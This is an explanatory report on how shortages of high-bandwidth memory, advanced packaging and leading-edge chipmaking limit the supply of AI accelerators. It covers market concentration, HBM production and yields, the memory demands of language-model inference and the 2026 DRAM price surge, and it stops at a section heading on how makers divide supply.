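# Memory and Chip Shortages as a Limit on AI Progress, and How Trade Restrictions Worsen Them

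## The parts of an AI chip and what makes one of them the limit

An AI accelerator is a chip built to train and run artificial intelligence models, together with the memory attached to it. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Training a model and running the finished model, which is called inference, both take very large numbers of accelerators, and for several years the factories that supply the parts have struggled to keep up with orders. Governments have meanwhile restricted trade in the chips, the memory and the machines that make them, through tariffs, bans on materials, and export controls, which forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them. How much the shortage slows AI depends first on which part is short and why.

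### From silicon disc to data centre

Chip production starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once. Machines use light to print circuit patterns onto it, layer by layer, and the factory then cuts the disc into small rectangles called dies. The processor dies in AI accelerators are advanced logic, meaning they are made with the finest production processes, here the 5-nanometre class and below. (The nanometre figures are names for process generations and no longer measure any particular feature on the chip.) Printing the finest patterns takes an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only the Dutch company ASML makes in volume. All this equipment must stand in a clean room, a factory space kept almost free of dust.

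A processor can only calculate as fast as numbers reach it. Ordinary computers and phones keep their working data in DRAM, a type of memory chip some distance from the processor. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of DRAM chips stacked and placed right beside the processor so that data moves very fast. The amount of HBM per accelerator is growing, from 141 gigabytes in Nvidia's H200 to 288 in its later B300, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware.

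Advanced packaging joins the processor die to the HBM stacks. The main version is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The die and the stacks lie side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with short, densely packed wires. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space.

The finished accelerator goes into a server, along with general-purpose processors (CPUs), ordinary DRAM, storage and networking equipment, and the servers go into a data centre that supplies power and cooling. The industry often measures large amounts of computing by power draw, so a gigawatt of AI capacity is the quantity of AI chips whose data centre draws one gigawatt. Epoch AI estimated that the components for accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost roughly $53 billion in 2025, which excludes everything beyond the chip itself.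 The other equipment can also run short. 凤凰网科技's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reported a finding by the market-research firm Counterpoint that cloud AI systems now have two GPUs for each CPU, down from four. Every added CPU needs ordinary DRAM of its own.

### Few suppliers at every step

Nvidia and the other designers rely on a handful of manufacturers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the markets with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to measure concentration. It squares each supplier's share of a market, adds the squares, and multiplies by 10,000:

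index = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market split equally among four firms scores 2,500. US agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Cloud computing, which often raises concerns about monopoly, scores 1,410.

Akimitsu's figure for HBM, 4,174, is based on 2025 sales. The figure falls to about 3,900 with the second-quarter 2026 shares in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). For contract chipmaking, where one company manufactures chips that others design, Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) gives the leader's share, and 蘇's *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (2026) adds the shares of its nearest rivals. Both use data from the research firm TrendForce.

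| Market | Leading suppliers | Index | Source of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, Q2 2026 | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | about 3,900 | Counterpoint Research |
| Contract chipmaking of all kinds, Q2 2026 | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | at least 5,300 | 蘇 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS), 2025 | TSMC about 90% | 8,100 | Akimitsu |
| EUV machines | ASML 100% | 10,000 | Akimitsu |

TSMC's 72.5% includes chips for cars and household goods that older factories can make. At 3 and 5 nanometres, Epoch AI credits the company with the vast majority of world capacity. The order among the HBM makers may have changed since June. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reported that the investment bank Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM sales at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix. Bernstein based the estimate on Korean regional export statistics, not on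 the companies' accounts.

The same three memory companies also dominate ordinary DRAM, with 87% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures reported in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). So the companies that decide how much HBM to make also largely decide how much memory is left for phones and laptops.

A high concentration index means that one company's decision, one government's order or one earthquake could remove most of the supply. It doesn't measure scarcity, because a monopolist can have idle machines and a market with twenty suppliers can still run short.

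### The fixed-proportions rule

An accelerator needs its parts in set amounts, and a surplus of one cannot stand in for a lack of another. No quantity of spare processor dies will do the job of a missing memory stack. Economists describe production of this kind with a simple formula:

chips made = min(logic / a, memory / b, packaging / c)

Here a, b and c are the amounts of processor silicon, HBM and packaging that one chip requires, and "min" means the smallest of the three results. The input with the smallest result is the binding constraint. Its supply sets total output, so more of the other inputs would not produce more chips.

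Suppose the world has enough logic in one year for 10 million chips, enough packaging for 9 million and enough memory for 7 million. It can make only 7 million chips. If TSMC doubles its packaging lines, the total is still 7 million. If memory makers produce 10% more, the total rises to 7.7 million. Once memory supply has grown by about 29%, there is enough for 9 million chips, and packaging becomes the limit.

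When memory is the limit, enough extra HBM for one chip allows one more accelerator to be built, so that memory can be worth far more to the buyer than its usual price. Epoch AI notes reports that large customers have offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix, and even for the EUV machines to go in them. Few companies would do this if they could simply order more memory.

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, reasoned similarly in July 2026, when an analyst asked whether competitors' packaging threatened the company. Wei answered that packaging was still short and that rivals entering packaging would help TSMC sell more wafers, according to the summary in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. That holds only for customers limited by packaging, because a customer waiting for HBM would not buy more wafers if more packaging became available.

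Real supply chains are more flexible than the formula in two ways. First, a, b and c change with the design. The memory needed for 7 million H200s would equip only about 3.4 million B300s. Chip counts can mislead here, because a B300 does far more work than an H200 and the switch would not halve the world's computing power. Designers can also stretch scarce memory across more chips by putting less on each one.

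The other is that the amounts available to AI can change even when total factory output is fixed. Accelerators from the four big designers used only about 11% of leading-edge logic in 2024 and 2025, so those designers could get more by outbidding makers of phones and PCs. For that reason Epoch AI calls logic a "softer" constraint than HBM or CoWoS, which have few other uses. Memory makers can also shift capacity between HBM and ordinary DRAM, since the two share factories. According to TrendForce findings reported by 권, SK hynix moved part of its HBM capacity to ordinary DRAM in 2026 when it had trouble qualifying its newest HBM with customers. The formula is therefore most reliable over a few quarters, when designs are settled and contracts signed.

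Stocks of half-finished chips can make it harder to identify the limiting part over shorter periods. Factories make the processor die first and attach the memory during packaging. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips that were partway through production in September 2025 had already used logic wafers but no HBM or packaging. High output from a logic factory in one quarter can therefore leave a stock of dies that still need memory in the next.

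### Expensive, scarce, and slowing AI

News coverage often conflates three claims about memory, each of which can be true without the others: HBM is expensive, HBM limits how many accelerators the industry can make, and the supply of accelerators limits how fast AI improves.

A part's expense is measured by its share of total cost. Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up roughly half of an accelerator's component cost in early 2024 and about two-thirds by late 2025. According to Akimitsu, if an input makes up a fraction θ of a product's unit cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises that cost by θ%. With θ at two-thirds, a 10% rise in the price of HBM raises the total component cost by nearly 7%. That increase hurts someone's profit margin, but it does not by itself reduce the number of chips available.

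The metal gallium, by contrast, accounts for a negligible part of a chip's cost, so its price could multiply with little effect on the total. But a chip that needs gallium cannot be made without it, and China produces about 99% of the world's primary supply. Akimitsu concludes that the danger with such inputs is losing them, not paying more for them. This conclusion is sound for minerals but does not apply to HBM, which is a large part of a chip's cost and also hard to get.

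Price also doesn't track scarcity closely. In May 2026, Epoch AI described all three HBM makers as effectively sold out. Yet TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026), from August, projects that the average HBM price will dip in 2026 before rising sharply in 2027. Someone who looked only at HBM prices in 2026 would have missed the shortage. Finding the binding constraint requires looking at quantities: which suppliers are sold out, whose output rises when a particular part arrives, and what sits unfinished in warehouses.

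Counts of wafers and memory stacks cannot establish how much a shortage slows AI progress. Developers choose how to divide their chips between training and inference, and they find ways to get more from each one. Existing chips also keep running when production falls. If the world had 20 million accelerators and made 7 million more in a year instead of 10 million, its stock would grow by 35% instead of 50%. How much that difference reduces AI capability depends on how strongly progress responds to computing power, which is a question about AI research.

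### Why supply reacts slowly

Memory supply has grown little despite a surge in prices, whereas in most markets such a surge brings out more goods fairly soon. DRAM makers took in nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier, while shipments rose by only about 4%, according to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. The average price per bit therefore rose to about four and a half times its level a year earlier. Counterpoint does not expect most of the major new memory factories to start production until 2028, 凤凰网科技 reported.

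Putting up the building takes only part of the time needed to open a chip factory. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in April, Wei said that construction of the company's second Arizona factory was complete but that volume production would begin only in the second half of 2027. 张 reported in *台积电法说会* that by October TSMC was installing the equipment and had moved the start to the third quarter of 2027. The gap between finishing the building and volume production is therefore well over a year, even for a 3-nanometre process that TSMC has run since 2022. Another 3-nanometre factory, which TSMC announced in October for its existing site in Tainan, should reach volume production in the first half of 2028.

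New processes take even longer. Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company's next generation takes five to seven years to go from development to high-volume output, and that "there are no shortcuts." TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget on the same call to between $60 billion and $64 billion, from at most $56 billion. Little of the extra money can produce wafers before 2027.

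Tools are a second source of delay. A chipmaker has to order its machines well ahead because toolmakers must prepare their own factories and suppliers. Wei said in April that TSMC was trying to pull in all the equipment it could and that supply was still "very tight", while in July the company said it foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion plans. Both statements can be true if the tools for the planned factories are on order and the difficulty is getting more of them sooner. Meanwhile, TSMC is converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work, which eases one shortage partly by taking capacity from another product.

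Wei said in October that the gap between supply and demand remained large. Customers kept raising their requests as TSMC expanded, he said, so it was unclear whether the gap would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

Memory makers also have reason to distrust a boom. A factory ordered when prices are high opens two or three years later, alongside those that competitors ordered at the same time, and if demand has cooled by then, they all sell into a glut. DRAM has a long history of such swings. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* expected Samsung, SK hynix and Micron to generate about $300 billion of free cash flow from DRAM in 2026, some 65% more than in the whole previous decade. Companies with that history will hesitate to build for the peak, even though lack of cash is no longer a plausible explanation for delay. It is hard to tell from outside how much of the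 present delay comes from hesitation and how much from the time needed to build and equip factories. Large buyers are now trying to overcome the hesitation with long-term agreements, multi-year contracts that reserve a supplier's future output, often with prepayment. These move part of the risk of the next glut from the memory maker to the customer.

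## How high-bandwidth memory is made and why AI needs so much of it

Until new factories open, memory makers can raise HBM output mainly by converting production lines that now make ordinary DRAM. A wafer of HBM yields only a third to a quarter as many bits as one of ordinary DRAM, because the dies are larger and more of them fail during production. AI companies still want HBM because a large language model may have to read tens of gigabytes from memory for every word it generates, and ordinary DRAM delivers that data too slowly.

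### From wafer to finished stack

HBM starts out like any other DRAM. Each memory cell holds one bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor, and the factory prints billions of cells on every die. Each stack of Micron memory in Nvidia's B300 has 12 dies of 24 gigabits (3 gigabytes) each, for a total of 36 gigabytes, according to the teardown in TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*.

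The dies need vertical wiring before they can be stacked, so the factory etches narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper to make through-silicon vias (TSVs). All the suppliers do this midway through production, before they add the upper layers of metal wiring, according to slides by Hsu (2025) for TrendForce. SK hynix says its HBM4, the newest generation, has more than 20,000 TSVs (ServeTheHome, *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). An ordinary DRAM factory lacks the tools for this step. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) calls those tools the main bottleneck in converting a line to HBM, and the industry now quotes HBM capacity as TSV capacity.

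Testing begins while the dies are still on the wafer. In the usual sequence, as SK hynix describes it, the manufacturer measures the chips' electrical properties, runs them under stress so that weak ones fail early, tests them, repairs them, and tests them again. Repair replaces faulty cells with spare ones. A bad die that testing misses can later spoil a whole stack, and SK hynix is reportedly reorganising part of its Cheongju site around wafer testing, according to DIGITIMES's *SK Hynix reportedly shifts Cheongju mask fab toward HBM yield push*.

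At this point the copper vias still end inside the silicon, so the factory attaches the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinds away its back to expose them. A standard wafer is 775 micrometres thick, but Hsu expected the dies in a 16-layer HBM4 stack to be 20 to 25 micrometres thick, with gaps of about 5 micrometres between them. The stack has to be level with the processor beside it, which is cut from a standard wafer, so every extra layer must fit into the same 775 micrometres. Thin dies warp and crack more easily. TrendForce reported that SK hynix was trying to make some of the upper dies thicker again by narrowing the gaps, but narrower gaps make it harder to inject the protective resin between the dies.

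Tiny solder bumps join the stacked dies, and the machines must align each die to within a few micrometres or less. Samsung and Micron put a film between the dies and press each layer with heat. SK hynix melts the solder for the whole stack at once, then fills the gaps with resin. Patel and colleagues say SK hynix's method has higher throughput and better cooling, but ServeTheHome's live notes from SK hynix's own talk list both as strengths of the film method.

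Very few suppliers make the bonding machines, so a dispute with one of them can threaten HBM production. The Korean toolmaker Hanmi had supplied all of SK hynix's HBM bonders until SK hynix placed a large order with a rival, Hanwha. In April 2025, Hanmi responded by withdrawing its service engineers from SK hynix's factories. Patel and colleagues judged that without them, SK hynix would have become unable to ship its main products within months, perhaps weeks, and that Samsung and Micron could not have filled the gap quickly. SK hynix placed a small order with Hanmi, and the engineers returned.

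A base die at the bottom of every stack carries signals between the DRAM above it and the processor. The maker tests the completed stack again as a unit. In older systems, memory went in last, but AI packaging now puts the HBM in early, so a defective stack would waste space on an expensive interposer.

The last step is customer qualification, in which a buyer such as Nvidia checks that a particular maker's memory works reliably in its own product. Each new stack height has to pass. In August 2026 SK hynix had 12-layer HBM4 in production, while the 16-layer version was still in qualification. Changes in the factory can require approval too. When SK hynix ordered bonders from Hanwha, they had not yet qualified for the memory it sells to Nvidia. A memory maker can therefore have working stacks and still be unable to sell them to its biggest customer.

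### How small faults add up

A stack works only if every joint in it works. If each layer attaches successfully with probability y, and faults occur independently, the share of good stacks with n layers is

stack yield = yⁿ

| Success per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% |

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, going from 12 to 16 layers raises the failure rate from 11% to 15%, and each failure destroys 16 dies instead of 12. To keep the yield at 89%, the maker would have to raise each step's success rate to about 99.25% while working with thinner dies.

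The formula probably overestimates the yield of tall stacks. Patel and colleagues point out that small defects accumulate, so a slight tilt in each of the first few layers may be harmless there but still leave the upper layers too misaligned to connect.

They also think the wafer stage loses more dies than the stacking that follows. The yields of the two stages multiply, so if 85% of the dies on a wafer were good and 89% of the stacks survived, about 75% of the dies would end up in a working product. Power for the upper dies has to travel through the lower ones, and DRAM needs a lot of it because the cells leak charge and the chip must keep rewriting them. In HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, SK hynix raised the number of power vias almost sixfold and cut one of the voltage losses along this path by up to 75%.

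Reliable yield figures are rare. Chen (2026) reported in *Samsung's HBM4E yield tops 70%, sharpening AI memory race* that Samsung's next product had passed 70% in internal reliability testing. If that were the yield of a 12-layer stack and all the losses came from the joints, about 97% of layers would bond successfully. But the product is not yet on sale, and yields in mass production may be higher or lower.

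Opinions differ on which production step limits HBM output most. In August 2025 Patel and colleagues named the TSV tools, whereas TechInsights' *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout* (2026) stresses the packaging of ultra-thin dies. Micron's management said in December 2025 that meeting demand would take more clean-room space. These views are compatible, because a company can have too few TSV tools on an existing line and no floor space for a new one.

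### Why a wafer of HBM holds so little

Micron gives up three gigabytes of DDR5, the current standard for ordinary DRAM in PCs and servers, for each gigabyte of HBM it makes, according to its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). The company calls this the "trade ratio" and said it rises with each generation. By June 2026, Micron put the ratio at more than 3 to 1, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked at the August conference whether newer products were narrowing the gap, Raghu Sreeramaneni, who works on HBM design at Micron, said it was "definitely not getting better", according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026).

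Most of the penalty comes from the design of the die. DRAM cells are grouped into banks, which the chip can read independently. An HBM4 die has 256 banks, compared with 32 in a DDR5 die. Reading many banks in parallel makes HBM fast, but the extra data paths, power lines and TSVs take up area that could have held memory cells. Patel and colleagues compared two SK hynix products and found that DDR4, the standard before DDR5, stored 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, 1.85 times as much as HBM3's 0.16.

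Dividing Micron's factor of three by 1.85 leaves about 1.6 for everything else, including failed dies, failed stacks, and the further growth of the dies since HBM3. The split is rough because the two figures come from different companies and product generations. It still gives Micron's number some outside support, which is useful because Micron's investors like to hear that memory will stay scarce.

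The upper end of the range comes from *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview in which Dylan Patel, the head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said that a wafer of ordinary DRAM yields four times as many bits as a wafer of high-bandwidth memory. At 3 to 1, the 288 gigabytes in one B300 use the same wafer area as 864 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, which would be enough for 72 phones with 12 gigabytes each. At 4 to 1, that area would supply 96 phones.

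The memory in a modern accelerator also takes far more silicon than the processor. In a typical GPU package that Micron showed, the dies in eight 12-layer HBM4 stacks had a combined area more than eight times that of the GPU (ServeTheHome, *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026).

### What HBM4 changes

HBM4 doubles the number of data connections per stack from 1,024 to 2,048. The specification, published in April 2025, allows up to 8 gigabits per second on each connection, or 2 terabytes per second per stack, according to the standards body JEDEC's announcement on Business Wire. Memory makers have since exceeded those speeds. Micron claims over 11 gigabits per second per connection, or about 2.8 terabytes per second per stack, compared with a little over 1.2 terabytes per second for its 12-layer HBM3E stacks.

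The base die is also changing. Samsung makes its HBM4 base die on a 4-nanometre logic process, mainly to save power, according to ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Micron designs and manufactures its own. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron's diverging approach to HBM4 base dies*, treats the choice of how to make the base die as a new area of competition over performance, yield and supply. HBM with a base die like Samsung's now needs a small amount of advanced logic capacity, for one base die per 12 or 16 memory dies.

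HBM4 was well into volume production by late 2026. Micron began shipping it in March for Nvidia's new Rubin accelerators, S&P Global reported. *HBM3E vs HBM4* (Sean, 2026) reports that in October SK hynix expected its HBM4 to overtake HBM3E during the fourth quarter, and Samsung put HBM4 at about 60% of its HBM sales. Micron's shipments for its 2026 financial year were still mostly HBM3E.

The new generation both eases and worsens the shortage, because it gives an accelerator more speed from the same number of gigabytes but uses more silicon for each gigabyte. The standard also allows taller stacks, with up to 16 layers and 64 gigabytes. SK hynix is preparing hybrid bonding for stacks of 20 or more layers. This method saves height by joining copper directly to copper, without solder bumps. Patel and colleagues doubted in 2025 that its yields would justify the cost soon, and the industry has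 postponed it before.

### Speed at the edge of the chip

A processor die can be at most about 26 by 33 millimetres, and all its external connections leave through the edges. Usually two edges connect to memory and the other two to other chips. So designers care about how much data can cross each millimetre of edge, and they have to stack memory chips because there is little room for more of them beside the processor.

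In the interview, Patel compared what the two kinds of memory deliver through the same stretch of edge, 11 to 13 millimetres long. Bandwidth, the amount of data moved per second, is the number of connections times the transfers per second, divided by eight to turn bits into bytes:

- HBM4: 2,048 × 10 billion / 8 ≈ 2.5 terabytes per second
- DDR5, 64 connections: 64 × 8 billion / 8 = 64 gigabytes per second
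- DDR5, 128 connections: 128 × 8 billion / 8 = 128 gigabytes per second

HBM4 moves data 20 to 40 times as fast as DDR5 for the space it occupies. Nearly all the difference comes from having many more connections, since each one runs only slightly faster.

A wafer of DDR5 holds three or four times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, but Patel argues that bandwidth per wafer is the better measure, and HBM provides more of it. A 36-gigabyte HBM3E stack uses as much silicon as 108 gigabytes of DDR5, or 54 dies of 16 gigabits each. Tom's Hardware gives about 8 gigabytes per second for a DDR5 die, so all 54 would supply roughly 430 gigabytes per second, about a third of what the HBM3E stack delivers. They would also need far more wiring than can fit along the edge of a processor.

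### Why every word needs so much data

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor has to fetch the model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training. It also has to use the earlier text, so the system stores a "key" and a "value" for every earlier token in what is called the KV cache. The key helps the model find which earlier tokens are relevant, and the value carries the information it takes from them. In a standard design, the processor rereads the whole cache for each new token, then adds another entry.

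Whether memory or calculation sets the pace depends on how much work the processor does with each byte it fetches. TrendForce's *Memory Wall Bottleneck* (2026) uses a standard formula called the roofline model:

speed = min(peak calculating speed, bandwidth × operations per byte)

Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second and read about 3 terabytes per second from memory, so it must do about 330 operations per byte read to reach its peak speed. Generating a token for one user takes two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Each weight takes up two bytes, so that is one operation per byte. At that rate the chip can manage only about 3 × 10¹² operations per second, or 0.3% of its peak, and spends the rest of the time waiting for data.

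Companies partly get around this by serving many users at once, so the processor can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. With a hundred users, the processor does about a hundred operations per byte of weights it fetches. This doesn't help with the KV cache, because every conversation has its own. Reading a prompt is also much less of a problem than writing an answer, because the processor handles all the prompt's tokens together and reuses each weight many times.

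The size of the KV cache follows from the design of the model:

cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Layers are the successive stages of the model, and each key-value head is a separate set of keys and values within a layer. The head size is how many numbers each key or value contains.

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model from 2025, has a published configuration with 94 layers, 4 key-value heads and a head size of 128. At two bytes per number, one token takes

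2 × 94 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 192,512 bytes

A conversation of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, therefore needs a cache of 19 gigabytes. The model's 235 billion weights need another 235 gigabytes if each takes one byte. A B300 with 288 gigabytes has room for the weights and the caches of only two such conversations. Designers have ways to shrink the cache, and this model already uses one by having its 64 attention heads share the 4 sets of keys and values.

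Memory bandwidth also limits how fast a model can generate text. Qwen3 uses only about 22 billion of its weights for any one token, so for a single user with a 100,000-token conversation, the chip must read 22 gigabytes of weights and 19 gigabytes of cache to generate each new token. At the B300's 8 terabytes per second, memory alone limits output to about 190 tokens per second. If eight DDR5 connections of the wider type replaced the eight HBM stacks, the limit would be about 25 tokens per second.

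The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted the interview, suggested that AI agents working alone for hours don't need quick responses and might run on ordinary DRAM. Dylan Patel answered that the processors would sit idle waiting for data, and that customers with valuable tasks don't want a job of a few hours to take a day. As evidence, he estimated that Anthropic could cut the price of its Opus 4.6 model to between a quarter and a fifth of its level by running it at about half speed, yet it offered no such option. This is one analyst's reading of the market in early 2026, and a long enough shortage could make slower, cheaper service more attractive.

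Patel lists calculating speed, memory capacity and the network between chips as possible limits besides memory speed, and which one matters most depends on the model and the number of users. But token-by-token writing now matters for training as well as for serving customers. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well, so much of the training is inference.

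### How much memory accelerators use

The table lists the memory in Nvidia's main accelerators. The Rubin figures assume eight 36-gigabyte HBM4 stacks running at the speed in Patel's example.

| Accelerator | Memory type | Capacity | Bandwidth | Processor dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | HBM2E | 80 GB | 2 TB/s | 1 |
| H100 | HBM3 | 80 GB | 3 TB/s | 1 |
| H200 | HBM3E | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 1 |
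| B200 | HBM3E | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 2 |
| B300 | HBM3E | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 2 |
| Rubin | HBM4 | 288 GB | about 20 TB/s | 2 |

Part of the increase in memory per package comes from Nvidia putting two large processor dies in each package, starting with the B200. Memory per die rose from 80 gigabytes in the A100 to 144 in Rubin. Rubin's memory is faster than the B300's but has the same capacity. Nvidia's 2025 plans for a later product, Rubin Ultra, included 1,024 gigabytes in a four-die package, or 256 gigabytes per die.

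Extra memory has relieved the pressure only briefly. Patel and colleagues observe that developers soon fill whatever becomes available with larger models and longer conversations, and relax their memory-saving techniques. Calculating speed is also growing faster than memory bandwidth. Micron's slides show it tripling every two years, while HBM bandwidth less than doubles. If that continues, processors will need to do more calculations with each byte they read from memory to stay as busy as they are now.

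Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped across the industry since 2022 have a total memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, equal to that of almost 9 million B200s. This total has grown by a factor of 4.1 per year. Epoch calculated it by multiplying quarterly shipments of chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei by the memory bandwidth of each model. Uncertainty over which versions customers bought gives a range of 68 to 75 million terabytes per second. The total includes chips that were waiting for a data centre or had already gone out of use, so the bandwidth in service was lower.

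Faster memory explains only part of that growth. Growing 4.1-fold per year means a 17-fold increase over two years, but the bandwidth of a single Nvidia accelerator rose less than threefold between the H100 and the B200. The rest must have come mostly from using more chips, each with its own stacks. Epoch AI found that AI chips already took more than 90% of all HBM in 2025, so AI companies can get little additional supply by outbidding other buyers.

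## The memory shortage of 2026 and who gets the supply

Few new factories were due to open in 2026, so memory makers raised HBM output largely by taking wafers from ordinary DRAM. The HBM shortage has therefore spread to almost every product that contains a memory chip.

### How the shortage arose

The shortage followed a glut. Demand for phones and PCs fell after the pandemic, memory prices collapsed, and Samsung, SK hynix and Micron all lost money on memory in 2023. They cut production and put off investment. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that memory sales then grew by nearly 79% in 2024 to $165 billion, which implies sales of about $92 billion in 2023. A new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and typically takes several years to start up, so projects shelved in 2023 could not add to the supply in 2026.

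Demand from AI arrived during this gap. CSIS cites projections that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet would together raise their annual spending on AI data centres from $217 billion in 2024 to roughly $650 billion in 2026, and that data centres would consume about 70% of the world's memory output that year. Much of that memory is ordinary DRAM for the servers around the accelerators. SK hynix's server DDR5 shipments grew by more than 40% between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to the translated earnings call in 董 (2026), *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*.

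The move to HBM then reduced the number of bits the factories could make, because HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. Suppose a maker has 100 wafers, each of which can hold one unit of ordinary DRAM, and raises the number it uses for HBM from 15 to 25. Its ordinary DRAM output falls from 85 units to 75, while its HBM output rises only from 5 units to about 8, so the total drops from 90 units to about 83.

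In June 2026, Micron listed the same problem among four reasons for slow supply growth, according to 杨 in *手握千亿美元保底长单！美光CEO*. The others were a lack of clean-room space, smaller gains from each new production process, and the size of construction projects, which compete for scarce labour and energy infrastructure.

### Prices and profits

The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 by September 2026. The Taiwanese company Team Group gave these figures on an earnings call, which Herbst (2026) covered in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory needs eight such chips, so their total contract cost rose from about $70 to $384.

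Prices are still rising, but more slowly. 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) gives increases in DRAM contract prices of about 80% in the second quarter, 40% in the third and 20% in the fourth, figures that TrendForce took from press reports. TrendForce's own fourth-quarter forecast is 10% to 15% for ordinary DRAM, or 15% to 20% with HBM included, according to 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). For 2027, TrendForce expects quarterly increases in ordinary DRAM prices to shrink from 5–10% at the start of the year to 0–5% in the second half (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). Compounded, those increases would total between 8% and 31% over the year. Taking the middle of each range, the average price in 2027 would be about 60% above the 2026 average, because the steepest rises came partway through 2026.

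HBM prices move differently because makers settle much of the next year's supply in advance. Micron has already reached agreements for the vast majority of its 2027 HBM supply, at significantly higher prices. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or about $6,900 to $12,700 for the 288 gigabytes in one Rubin accelerator.

At $48 a chip, DDR5 costs $3 per gigabit. HBM would have to sell for about $9 per gigabit to bring in the same revenue per wafer, before counting the cost of stacking. So at current contract prices, a maker can earn more by using a wafer for ordinary server memory than for HBM. SK hynix seems to face this problem too, since it expects the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM to narrow significantly in 2027. HBM prices may have to rise to keep makers from moving wafers back to ordinary DRAM.

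In the makers' latest results, Samsung posted record third-quarter profit and revenue on surging chip demand, and SK hynix posted a record third-quarter operating profit of $62.8 billion. The figures come from Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026), Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026) and Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026).

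| Company | Quarter | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, chip division | July–September 2026 | 147.1 trillion won (about $110 billion) | Operating profit of 106.5 trillion won, a 72% margin |
| SK hynix | July–September 2026 | 104.6 trillion won (about $79 billion) | Operating profit of 83.3 trillion won, an 80% margin |
| Micron | Fourth quarter of its 2026 financial year | $54.2 billion | Net income of $37.7 billion, with a gross margin of 87% |

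Micron's DRAM revenue rose 27% from the previous quarter, mostly because prices rose by a high-teens percentage. Shipments grew by only around 5%.

Cloud companies account for most of the spending on memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that their capital spending will rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. It puts the share going to DRAM and NAND flash, which is used for long-term storage, at 47% in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If those estimates are right, their spending on memory will grow by more than their total capital spending in 2027. With total capital spending in 2025 set at 100, the amount left for processors, buildings, power and everything else would fall from about 105 in 2026 to 95 in 2027. A forecast that extreme may not come true, partly because customers would look for ways to buy less memory.

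### How the makers divide the supply

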